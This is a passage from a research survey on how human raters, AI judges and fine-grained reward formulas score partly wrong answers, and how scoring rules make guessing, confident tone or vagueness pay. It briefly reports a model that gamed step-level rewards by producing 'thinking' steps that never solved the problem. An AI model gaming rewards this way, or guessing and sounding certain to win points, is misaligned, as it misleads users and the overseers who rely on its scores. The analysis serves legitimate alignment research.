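*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people find errors when that is their only task. The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was used as the correct label. Crowdworkers then judged the same sentences, and so did an AI judge that split each sentence into claims and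 searched the web for evidence.

| Who judged | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|
| One crowdworker | 75.1 |
| Majority of crowdworkers | 80.6 |
| AI judge | 87.7 |
| AI judge, with crowdworkers deciding the cases it was unsure of | 89.3 |
| The same, with crowdworkers seeing the evidence it had found | 91.3 |

These crowdworkers averaged about 25 sentences an hour, or nearly two and a half minutes each. Hosking and colleagues' checkers spent only a little longer on two whole texts, which makes their low detection rates less surprising.

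If crowdworkers misjudge one sentence in four, the chance of at least one mistake rises quickly with the length of the answer. Assuming mistakes are independent, a single crowdworker would judge all four sentences of the biography of Mary I correctly only 32% of the time. A majority vote would do so 42% of the time, and the best combination of crowdworkers 69%.

Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which told crowdworkers to accept a claim if no reputable source contradicted it. They could also mark a sentence "unsupported", which the researchers counted as a verdict of inaccurate. A crowdworker who found no source on whether Mary disliked oysters could therefore either accept the claim or mark it "unsupported". The researchers also counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong verdict, and the same scoring rule discourages language models from admitting ignorance.

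The combined system worked because people and the AI judge failed on different sentences. The AI judge answered each question many times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI judge was right 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers chose that cut-off using the same sentences they used for the final score, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should.

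When crowdworkers saw the AI judge's reasoning and verdicts, they tended to follow them, so they did better on the sentences it had judged correctly and worse on the others. When they saw only its search results and the passages it had selected, single raters improved from 71.3% to 79.3% where the judge was right and did no worse where it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

Practice improved crowdworkers' accuracy more than bonuses did. In a later round, crowdworkers from the same pool judged 82.7% of sentences correctly without any help. By then the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI judge's verdicts and confidence lowered it. In a separate test on the difficult sentences, the researchers offered to double the pay of anyone who got at least 80% right, but accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%. Low effort is therefore only part of the reason crowdworkers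 miss errors, and a developer might gain more by keeping and training the same raters than by paying new ones a bonus.

An accuracy figure doesn't show whether raters accept false sentences or reject true ones, and the difference matters a great deal for training. Accepting false sentences rewards guessing, as a lenient automatic checker does, while rejecting true ones teaches a model to leave out things it knows.

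### What raters are told and what they notice

Developers can also tell raters how to weigh errors. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives the guidelines for a set of comparisons that Nvidia used to train reward models. Raters had to prioritize adherence to the user's instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. They also had to search the internet when unsure of a fact, prefer an answer that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, and treat an incomplete answer as less correct than a complete one.

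The raters then chose how much better one answer was. If only one answer was correct, they had to rate it "much better", the strongest verdict. They could choose "slightly better" only when the two answers were equally correct. This rule penalises incorrect answers heavily, but it works best when an answer is simply right or wrong. If one mixed answer has a single wrong date and another has four false claims, both count as incorrect, and raters have to use their own judgement to compare them.

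Raters could also declare both answers invalid. In Nvidia's example, one answer says that 1pm in San Francisco is 8pm in Singapore and the other says 10pm. The correct answer is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on the season. The team left these judgments out of the data, so the reward model was not trained on pairs that every rater rejected.

Even with these guidelines, agreement on the raw preferences was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team raised it to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar verdicts on each pair and discarding pairs on which raters still disagreed or had no clear preference. This makes the data cleaner, but it can remove verdicts that correctly identify factual errors. If four raters like a fluent answer and a fifth looks up a date and finds it wrong, the filter would drop the fifth verdict as an outlier.

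Raters also explained their choices in writing, and Nvidia used a language model to classify the explanations. About 61% discussed correctness or completeness, and 78% discussed helpfulness. Only 16% discussed truthfulness specifically, while 38% discussed how well the answers were written. Only 0.3% mentioned how authoritative or assertive an answer sounded. Wang and colleagues think such stylistic reasons were rare because their guidelines worked. But people can only report influences they are aware of, and a rater who believes a claim because it sounds confident will probably describe the answer as correct.

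The same person can also rate the same answer differently on different occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often have no settled opinion of an answer and form one on the spot from whatever stands out at that moment. In a public set of ratings on a 100-point scale, they found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored the same or nearly the same exchange. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs. One person gave 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

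Their examples mostly concern values and small talk, and they accept that people probably have stable views when one answer is clearly better than another. Ratings of mixed answers can be stable or unstable, depending on the error. A rater who spots a dangerous dose will presumably mark the answer down every time, but may mark down a useful guide for a wrong date only when they happen to be thinking about dates. Averaging over several raters would reduce this variation, but it would not remove a preference that most raters share, such as a liking for long, assertive answers.

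### The eight claims under an inattentive rater

The example of five likely claims and three guesses shows how missed errors change a model's incentives. Suppose a rater adds 1 point for each claim that seems true and subtracts 9 for each claim they know is false. If the rater notices every error, the break-even probability is 0.9, as before.

Suppose the rater notices only a share d of the false claims. Each false claim the rater misses earns a point, as a true claim does. A claim with probability p of being true then changes the expected score by 1 − 10d(1 − p), and the break-even probability falls to 1 − 1/(10d). As rough values for d, the table uses the ratios between crowdworkers' and authors' error rates in Hosking and colleagues' second experiment. These ratios describe whole texts, not single claims, so the figures are only illustrative.

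| Share of false claims noticed | Five claims | Eight claims | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5 | −9.5 | 0.9 |
| 57% (cautious tone) | 3.6 | −2.0 | 0.82 |
| 20% (no tone instruction) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 9% (authoritative tone) | 4.8 | 6.4 | 0 |

This rater is very strict about the errors they notice, yet a model that writes in an authoritative tone gains points by adding any claim, even one certain to be false. The model can also choose its tone, and the same eight claims earn −2.0 points in a cautious tone and 6.4 in an authoritative one. Training on these scores would therefore encourage the model to guess and to sound certain about its guesses.

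A heavier penalty could in principle make up for the missed errors. A rater who notices 20% of false claims would have to subtract 49 points for each one they notice to bring the break-even probability back to 0.9, and a rater who notices 9% would have to subtract about 110. An answer's score would then depend mostly on whether the rater happened to look up a false claim.

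## AI judges: one score for a partly wrong answer

Developers often replace human raters with AI judges, which are faster and cheaper. They write a prompt containing the question, the answer, a scoring scale and often a reference answer, and the judge returns one score. Different judges often give similar scores for the same prompt. But many prompts don't specify what a partly wrong answer is worth, so that is left to each judge.

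### Six graders and fifteen essays

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, compared AI judges with human examiners on essays from a mock Thai bar exam. Forty-two law students and practitioners took the exam, and the researchers added essays by eight language models without telling the examiners. Three trained examiners wrote the three questions and the model answers. All three examiners then marked the same 15 essays, which came from five of the participants. (One of the five was Claude 4.6 Opus, which later marked its own essays as an AI judge.)

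The main AI judges were Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. They received the same material as the examiners: the question, the model answer, the essay and the official grading regulation. The regulation sets a score out of 10, based on whether the conclusion is right and how good the reasoning is.

| Reasoning | Right conclusion | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
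| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | |

An essay can therefore earn more for a wrong conclusion with good reasoning than for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the AI judges. Both figures are rough because there were so few essays, and almost all of the gap comes from three essays on one question. On the other 12 essays, alpha was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the AI judges.

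### A right conclusion with a missing citation

The question was about a company that had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. Two of the former directors then ordered 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The seller can demand payment from the company, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. A second part of the question was about a contract the new directors had signed.

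One essay reached the right conclusion on both parts. It explained that outsiders could not have known about the change of directors, but it never cited Section 1023/1. The table shows its marks and those of the two other essays the examiners disagreed on.

| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
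| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The graders agreed that the first essay's conclusions were right and that it lacked the citation, but they disagreed about how much the omission should count. Examiner A treated the missing citation as decisive and gave minimal credit. Examiner B thought the essay had applied the rule without naming it. The AI judges rated the reasoning "acceptable", a category none of the examiners chose. The regulation doesn't define "unusable", "acceptable" or "good", and the researchers deliberately didn't have the examiners compare their standards beforehand.

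The regulation requires graders to score each issue separately, and the model answer gives five points to each part of the question. Section 1023/1 matters only to the first part, so an essay that lost every point on the first part could still earn five on the second. Examiner A's mark of 1 is therefore close to all-or-nothing grading, unless Examiner A also found the second part nearly worthless, but the published comment has no such criticism.

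### Does agreement mean accuracy?

The AI judges' consistency doesn't show that they marked the disputed essays more accurately, because nobody has established the correct marks. The examiners' average for the first essay was 5.3 and the AI judges' average was 5.7. A test that compared the AI judges with the examiners' average would rate them as accurate here, even though no examiner thought the essay deserved a 5 or a 6.

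Without Examiner A, alpha between the other two examiners was 0.76, almost the same as the AI judges' 0.77. The AI judges' agreement depended heavily on the documents they were all given. Their alpha fell to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer.

Another essay shows how similar scores can hide a disagreement about whether an answer is right. Examiners B and C gave it 4 and 3, apparently for good reasoning that led to a wrong conclusion. The AI judges gave it 4, 4 and 5.5, but all three considered the conclusion right and the reasoning weak. If the examiners were correct, the AI judges all made the same mistake, which would be hard to detect from the scores alone.

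Using more AI judges didn't reproduce Examiner A's strict reading either. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 26 models, and 22 of them gave the three disputed essays an average of at least 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to Examiner A, giving two of the essays 1 and 0.5, but it gave the third 5.5. This suggests that AI judges read the regulation in a similar way, but three essays on one question don't show how they would read other rubrics.

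Some of the smaller models gave partial credit in ways that would harm training. GPT-5.4 Mini often noted that an essay's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then put it in the "good" category because the conclusion was right. Training on those scores would do little to improve a model's reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every one of the 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5, so most improvements to an essay would not raise its score.

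### How the prompt sets the credit

A developer can settle some of these questions in advance in the judge's prompt. Suppose a user asks whom Mary I married and in what year, and a model answers, "She married Philip of Spain in 1556." The husband is right but the year is wrong. The answer's score depends on which of the following rules the developer chooses.

- **Any matching part counts.** Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested a simple program that accepts any answer containing one of the listed reference answers. If "Philip of Spain" is on the list, the answer gets full credit.
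- **Two levels.** One of the AI judges in the same study gives 1 to a complete and accurate answer and 0 to everything else, including partly correct answers.
- **Five levels.** Another judge chooses from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Its prompt reserves 0.5 for useful answers with clear deficiencies, and makes a false statement worse than leaving the same fact out.
- **A cap.** Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, have a judge score qualities such as correctness from 0 to 100. A wrong central claim should normally keep the correctness score below 40, and a false claim about something essential to the task can never leave it above 40.

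The table also gives scores for a second answer, "She married Philip of Spain", which leaves out the year. The scores are based on one plausible reading of each rule (with the cap as a fraction of 100), so a real judge might give different ones.

| Rule | Wrong year | No year | Break-even probability for stating a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any matching part counts | 1 | 1 | None, since the year never affects the score |
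| Two levels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five levels | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Cap at 40 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

Suppose a fully correct answer scores 1, the same answer without the year scores a, and the same answer with a wrong year scores w. If a year has probability p of being right, stating it scores p + (1 − p)w on average. This is higher than a when p is above the break-even probability, (a − w)/(1 − w).

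The two-level rule encourages even the least likely guesses, although it looks the strictest. As with plain right-or-wrong marking, leaving out the year already scores 0, so a wrong guess can't lower the score. The five-level rule discourages unlikely guesses only because its prompt tells the judge to score a false statement lower than an omission. If the judge ignored that instruction and gave 0.5 whether the year was wrong or missing, the break-even probability would fall to 0.

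The cap can discourage guessing or reward it, depending on which claims the judge considers central. In the example of five likely claims and three guesses, suppose an answer without errors scores 100 if it has all eight claims and 80 if it has only the five likely ones, and any false central claim reduces the score to 40. If every claim is central, the five-claim answer averages 71 and the eight-claim answer 46. If only the five likely claims are central and each wrong guess loses 10 points, the eight-claim answer averages 75, while the five-claim answer still averages 71.

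Liu and Wang's system can also be much harsher than the cap suggests. For each request, a language model writes a list of criteria and labels each a "hard rule" or a "principle". Each hard rule scores 1 or 0, and the cap applies only to principles. The total is the number of hard rules the answer satisfies, plus a fraction below 1 based on its average score for principles. An answer that fails one more hard rule than another therefore always ranks lower, however good the rest of it is. The instructions for writing criteria allow an accurate historical date to be a hard rule, so the wrong wedding year could lower the score by a whole point.

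The choice of criteria can also decide which of two answers wins. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a user asks what $120,000 will become in 30 years without giving an interest rate. One answer asks for the rate. The other assumes 3% and gives $336,960.71, but the correct figure at that rate is $291,271.50. Liu and Wang's criteria included a hard rule that any calculation must be correct, and their judge scored the first answer 2.99 and the second 1.54. A rival system's criteria required a calculation and a clear numerical result, and its judge preferred the answer with the wrong figure in all six comparisons.

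Feng and colleagues tested the two-level and five-level judges on 384 short factual answers that people had labelled correct or incorrect. Incorrect answers received 0.071 on average from the five-level judge and 0.027 from the two-level judge. But correct answers lost 0.161 with five levels and 0.198 with two, often because the list of reference answers was incomplete or out of date. For example, the two-level judge gave 0 to the statement that Columbus is the largest city in Ohio because the reference answer was still Cleveland.

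Partial credit can also be less repeatable. When Feng and colleagues ran four earlier AI graders twice, verdicts such as "partial" changed between runs much more often than verdicts of correct or incorrect. As with human raters, averaging repeated scores would reduce this noise but not a consistent bias.

Developers can instead use several judges and combine their scores. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, used ten judges for qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and creativity. In a plain average, truthfulness counts for only a tenth of the score, so even a completely false answer may lose little if the other judges score it highly. A trained formula predicted the study's target ratings better than a plain average did. However, a language model produced those ratings while playing characters such as a student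 or a CEO, so the result doesn't show which method deals better with false claims.

### The same answer on a different scale

Even the range of the scoring scale can change how much credit an answer gets. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini judge 2,284 of its own answers on 13 numerical scales, keeping the answers and criteria the same. They then converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. Of the scores on the other scales, 14.2% differed from the 0–5 scale's scores by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20.

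Some of the scales were deliberately odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48, but common scales also changed the scores. About 10% of scores moved by more than a tenth of the range on a 0–10 scale, and about 11% did on a 0–100 scale. Rounding to whole numbers on the 0–5 scale can't explain these changes, because it moves a score by at most a tenth of the range.

The type of task mattered too. On the 0–100 scale, a test of following instructions had 24.2% of its scores move by more than 10 points, compared with 5.0% for a set of maths problems. This may be because an answer can follow some instructions and break others, while a maths answer is usually right or wrong. If so, mixed answers may be especially sensitive to the scale, though Kim and colleagues didn't test them separately.

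This happens partly because the judge tends to give familiar numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 58.5% of answers a 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, it gave 78.9% of the same answers the maximum. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% in maths, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on a set of difficult open-ended requests.

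These changes affected some answers more than others, so they could change which answer gets the higher reward. A new scale that moved every score by the same amount would make little difference to training that compares several answers to the same question.

### A preference for vague answers

A model can avoid stating a wrong year by being vague. "Mary married a foreign prince in the 1550s" is true and hard to get wrong, but it is less useful than "Mary married Philip of Spain in 1554" because it gives less information. Unlike a hedge, the vague claim expresses no doubt.

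*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges reward vague writing. GPT-4o answered 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology, then rewrote the answers to make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, an answer saying that exercise reduces visceral fat and the risk of diabetes might become one saying that it supports health and well-being. People and AI judges then chose between the two versions.

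The AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the vague version more often than people did. Four reward models also favoured vague answers, and disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may have gone uncriticised in the training data because they are harder to prove false. Newer judges may behave differently. The experiment also added vagueness to answers, not factual errors, so it doesn't show how much a judge would deduct for a false claim.

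The preference could still affect how a model handles its uncertain claims. If a judge marks down a wrong year but scores "in the 1550s" at least as high as the right one, the model does best by always writing "in the 1550s", even when it could give the right year. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by training reward models on extra examples in which a specific answer beat a vague one. The models' disagreement with human raters about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, and their results on a general test of reward models barely changed.

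## Fine-grained human feedback: rewarding sentences instead of whole answers

When a grader gives a whole answer one score, the model gets no information about which sentence lost credit. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark the faulty parts of answers, then used those marks to reward or penalize each part separately.

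### From marked errors to reward models

The questions were ambiguous, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. A good answer has to name both Robert Borden, who left office that year, and Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. Each question came with Wikipedia passages containing the relevant facts. Wu and colleagues trained T5-large, an early Google model, on 1,000 human-written answers, then had it answer the remaining questions. Fifteen crowdworkers, chosen through a qualifying task, marked three kinds of problem in its answers.

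| Problem | Unit judged | Agreement between two workers | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | 83% | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 0.3 |

A sub-sentence is a stretch of text that ends at a comma, a semicolon or the end of the sentence. Workers highlighted the exact words at fault, but they seldom agreed on where an error started and ended, so the researchers applied each mark to the whole sub-sentence or sentence. Workers could see the passages, which probably made false claims much easier for them to find than for the crowdworkers who rated overall quality in earlier studies. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers for overall quality.

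Workers did not check irrelevant text for truth, so a false aside counted only as irrelevant. Of the errors they highlighted, 76% were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and 24% were factual. Three quarters of the answers also left out information that the passages contained.

Wu and colleagues then trained one reward model for each kind of problem. The relevance and factuality models predict whether a unit contains an error, and give +1 if it doesn't and −1 if it does. The completeness model scores the whole answer, and learned to do so from pairs of answers in which one covered more of the needed information. For comparison, they trained a fourth reward model on the same workers' overall preferences between answers.

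The preference model predicted which of two answers people preferred only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The completeness model picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall quality is harder to judge than one specific fault. That is plausible, but the two tests weren't equally hard. A program built the completeness pairs by checking which passage sentences each answer drew on, and a pattern produced by such a rule may be easier to learn than human preferences.

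The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. About 68% of the sentences in its training data had no factual errors, so a model that labeled every sentence error-free would have scored only about ten points lower on similar data.

### The reward formula

The method pays each reward at the end of the unit it concerns. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the reward at token t is:

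r(t) = 0.3 Rel(t) + 0.5 Fact(t) + 0.3 Comp(t) − β log(P(t)/P₀(t))

Rel(t) is +1 or −1 if a sub-sentence ends at token t, and 0 otherwise. Fact(t) works the same way for sentences. Comp(t) is the completeness score at the last token of the answer and 0 elsewhere. The final term is the KL penalty, in which P(t) is the probability the model now gives the token and P₀(t) is the probability it gave before this training. The researchers set β, the strength of the penalty, to 0.3.

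The four-sentence biography of Mary I has five sub-sentences, because its last sentence contains a comma. All five are relevant, so they earn 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The two sentences without errors earn 0.5 each and the two with errors lose 0.5 each, so the factuality term is 0. Leaving out the KL penalty, the total is 1.5 plus 0.3 times the completeness score. The completeness score would probably be low because the biography omits Mary's religious policy.

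### Where the reward falls and how it adds up

The formula differs from a single overall score in two ways that are easy to confuse. It places rewards at particular points in the text, and it adds up good and bad parts by a particular rule. A developer could use either without the other, by calculating the biography's total but giving it all as a reward at the last word, or by spreading an overall preference score across the sentences.

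The position of a reward in the answer affects how easily the model can learn from it. If the whole reward comes at the end, the training algorithm has to determine which earlier words affected it. A second network, the value model, helps by estimating at each point how much reward is still to come. With sentence rewards, the penalty for naming Anne Boleyn comes at the end of that sentence, and the algorithm attributes most of it to the words that caused it.

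In a separate experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues came close to testing placement alone. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, and an automatic detector scored the toxicity of the result from 0 to 1. One version of the training paid 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. The other paid, after each sentence, the toxicity before the sentence minus the toxicity after it. If T₀ is the score before the first sentence and Tₙ the score after the last, these payments add up to

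(T₀ − T₁) + (T₁ − T₂) + … + (Tₙ₋₁ − Tₙ) = T₀ − Tₙ.

This differs from 1 − Tₙ only by a constant that the model can't influence, so both versions rank finished texts in the same order. Yet sentence rewards reduced average toxicity, measured on the worst of four samples per prompt, from 0.192 to 0.081, while a single reward reduced it only to 0.130. The two versions also used different training settings, including a weaker KL penalty for the sentence rewards, which may explain part of the gap. But a weaker penalty usually makes text less fluent, and the model trained on sentence rewards was more fluent than the other.

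Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They spread the single score from an ordinary reward model over the answer, giving more to the tokens that the reward model had weighted most heavily when computing the score. They prove that a model that is optimal under the spread-out reward is also optimal under the original one. In their experiments, spreading the reward made training faster and more stable. Where rewards are placed within an answer can therefore help a model find good answers, but which answers count as good depends on how the rewards are added up.

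Adding up rewards is risky because the total can grow with the number of parts. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for each step of its reasoning and learned to produce only "thinking" steps, which scored well but never solved the problem. The paper proposes valuing a chain of steps by its worst remaining step instead. That makes sense for a proof, where one bad step ruins the result, but under this rule the biography of Mary would score no better than one in which every sentence was false.

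### When a doubtful sentence pays

A reward of +1 for a sentence without errors and −1 for a false one is the earlier rule with a penalty of 1. A sentence with probability p of being true receives 2p − 1 on average, so the break-even probability is 0.5. Multiplying both rewards by the weight of 0.5 doesn't change the break-even probability.

The relevance term does change it, because a relevant sentence also earns 0.3 for each sub-sentence, whether or not it is true. The table, which ignores completeness and the KL penalty, shows what happens when a model adds one more sentence.

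| Added sentence | Reward if true | Reward if false | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality term only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relevant, one sub-sentence | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Relevant, two sub-sentences | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant, one sub-sentence | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

A relevant sentence with a comma in it therefore earns a positive reward even when it is certain to be false. A true sentence still earns one point more than a false one, so the reward encourages the model to get facts right when it can. But when the model lacks the relevant fact, guessing earns more than leaving the sentence out.

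Suppose each claim in the example of five likely claims and three guesses has its own short, relevant sentence. The factuality term is again the same for both versions, at 2.25. Adding the relevance term brings the five-claim answer to 3.75 and the eight-claim answer to 4.65. The completeness term would presumably widen the gap.

Judging whole sentences also makes the reward depend on how claims are divided into sentences. If a sentence has probability q of being free of errors, adding a claim that is correct with probability p lowers that probability to pq, so the extra claim cannot raise the expected factuality reward. Putting the same claim in a new sentence raises the expected reward whenever p is above 0.5, so a model would do best to give each reliable claim its own sentence. Rewriting Mary's biography as eight sentences with one claim each would raise its factuality reward from 0 to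 2 without correcting any errors.

The reward model's mistakes lower the threshold further. If false sentences were as common in its test data as in its training data, its accuracy figures imply that it caught about 72% of them and wrongly flagged about 20% of the sentences without errors. The break-even probability for the factuality term alone would then be about 0.42.

### Results in 2023

Wu and colleagues compared their method with the starting model and with ordinary training on overall preferences. The factuality score is the share of test sentences that the factuality model classified as free of errors.

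| Training | Factuality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.749 | 0.513 |
| Overall preferences | 0.781 | 0.482 |
| Fine-grained feedback | 0.816 | 0.513 |

The comparison is biased towards fine-grained feedback, because the factuality model that measured the result also supplied the reward. But people who marked errors in 200 test answers confirmed the ranking. They also found the fine-grained model's answer more complete than the preference-trained model's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%.

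The fine-grained model had a slight advantage in overall quality. People rated its answer better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in 45%. If these judgements covered the same 200 answers, that is 61 wins against 49 losses, a gap that chance could easily produce. Still, the preference-trained model didn't come out ahead on overall quality, even though it was trained for it.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from where the rewards were placed. The preference-trained model learned from one score at the end. The fine-grained model's rewards were placed differently, but they were also added up differently, covered separate criteria and were based on different human labels.

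More accurate reward models might not have helped, according to *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024). They used the same data to train T5 models with reward models of varying accuracy, and the moderately accurate reward models produced the best results. But they measured those results with other reward models, and the one for factuality was right only 77.8% of the time, so its errors may partly explain the finding.

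### What each term teaches

Wu and colleagues also trained the model without one of the three terms. The figures below come from the development set, a separate group of questions, so they differ slightly from the test results.

| Terms used | Factuality | Relevance | Completeness | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.825 | 0.516 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance term | 0.771 | 0.249 | 0.742 | 179 |
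| No factuality term | 0.640 | 0.716 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness term | 0.799 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance term, the only one that discouraged padding, the model copied long stretches of the passages into its answers. Completeness rose sharply because an answer that repeats most of the source leaves little out.

Without the factuality term, answers became short, direct and often false. The factuality score fell below the starting model's 0.735 on these questions, so reinforcement learning with only the other two terms had made the model less accurate. One question asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012. The model trained without the factuality term answered about $2 billion, which the passage gives as the total cost of the disaster, including compensation, towing and scrapping. The model trained on all three terms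 correctly reported that figure as the total.

Changing the weight of the relevance term had a similar effect. With a weight of 0.4, answers averaged 75 words and scored 0.760 for factuality. With 0.2, they averaged 110 words and scored 0.860. The model made most of its factual errors in direct answers, while background copied from the passages was usually accurate. A strong reward for relevance therefore pushed the model towards the sentences it was most likely to get wrong. It also lowered the break-even probability for these sentences, from 0.3 at a weight of 0.2 to 0.1 at a weight of 0.4 when the sentence had one sub-sentence.

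The drop in factuality without the relevance term doesn't fit this pattern, since copied text should be accurate. The factuality model may have been less reliable on such long and repetitive answers.

### Reading a passage and knowing a fact

The study provides little evidence about honesty, because the model always had access to the source passages. It could improve its factuality score by copying more carefully, without learning which facts it knew. A model that answers from memory has to judge how far to trust that memory, and the experiment neither trained nor tested that judgement.

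Like FActScore, the labels could discourage a model from using facts it had learned in training, because workers marked a claim as an error if the passages didn't support it. They made an exception for common-sense facts, such as that a bicycle has two wheels.

The model also had no option to abstain, and the workers' guidelines had no category for hedges. The guidelines defined irrelevant text as anything that was neither an answer nor important background. "I am not sure" would probably have lost 0.3 as irrelevant and gained 0.5 for containing no false fact, for a net 0.2, and the answer would then have lost credit for missing information. These values are a side effect of the formula, and nobody chose them as the right score for admitting doubt.

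### What later work has kept and dropped

Some later researchers still collect human marks on parts of an answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) trains coding agents on stretches of work that people have marked as positive, neutral or negative, though each stretch covers the agent's response to a whole request. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) uses the marks to rewrite disliked passages one at a time, then trains the model to prefer each new version to the old one. Annotation took 9% longer than choosing between two answers. The resulting model had an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1612 for a model trained on ordinary preferences, which gives it an expected score of 0.53 against that model.

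*Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) also keeps separate criteria. It scores each section of a long text on whether it follows the outline, fits what came before and addresses the question, then averages the three scores. None of these scores directly measures whether the section's claims are true.

AI checkers have often replaced people in judging factual errors, as in FactAlign, which trains on verdicts about single sentences. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, had the model being trained check its own claims against Wikipedia. They also compared giving the same feedback once per answer, once per sentence and once per claim. The table shows the average FActScore on three sets of questions.

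| Model | Before training | Per answer | Per sentence | Per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.639 | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.686 |

Placing rewards more precisely helped both models, but FActScore doesn't account for refusals. With rewards per claim, Qwen answered 59% of the biography prompts, down from 73%, and made fewer true claims when it did answer. Llama's improvement is more convincing on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Its true claims per answer rose from 4.6 before training to 6.2, and its false claims fell from 2.4 to 2.1.

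Many developers have since stopped assigning rewards to specific parts of an answer. A popular training method called GRPO has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. As *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) points out, every token in an answer then gets the same credit, whether it is part of a crucial deduction or filler. This is simple and works well for problems with one checkable result, but in a mixed answer, the false claims lower the credit that the true ones get.

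*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) again assigns rewards to specific parts of an answer, but drops the fixed bonus for true content. An AI judge compares each claim with a source document and picks out the words that make a claim wrong. Each wrong token gets −1, and the tokens in supported claims share positive credit equal to the total penalty. If an answer has 3 wrong tokens and 30 in supported claims, each of the 30 gets 0.1. The total is always zero when an answer contains both wrong tokens and supported claims, so a model can't raise it by adding more true sentences.

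Li and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed +1 for every supported token, using Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of answers with no unsupported claim and, in brackets, a score for how much of the original model's information the answers kept.

| Test | Before training | Balanced credit | Fixed +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (conflicting evidence) | 68.2% | 97.5% (96.2) | 76.3% (90.2) |
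| RAGTruth (answers from documents) | 40.4% | 98.4% (71.1) | 72.2% (89.8) |
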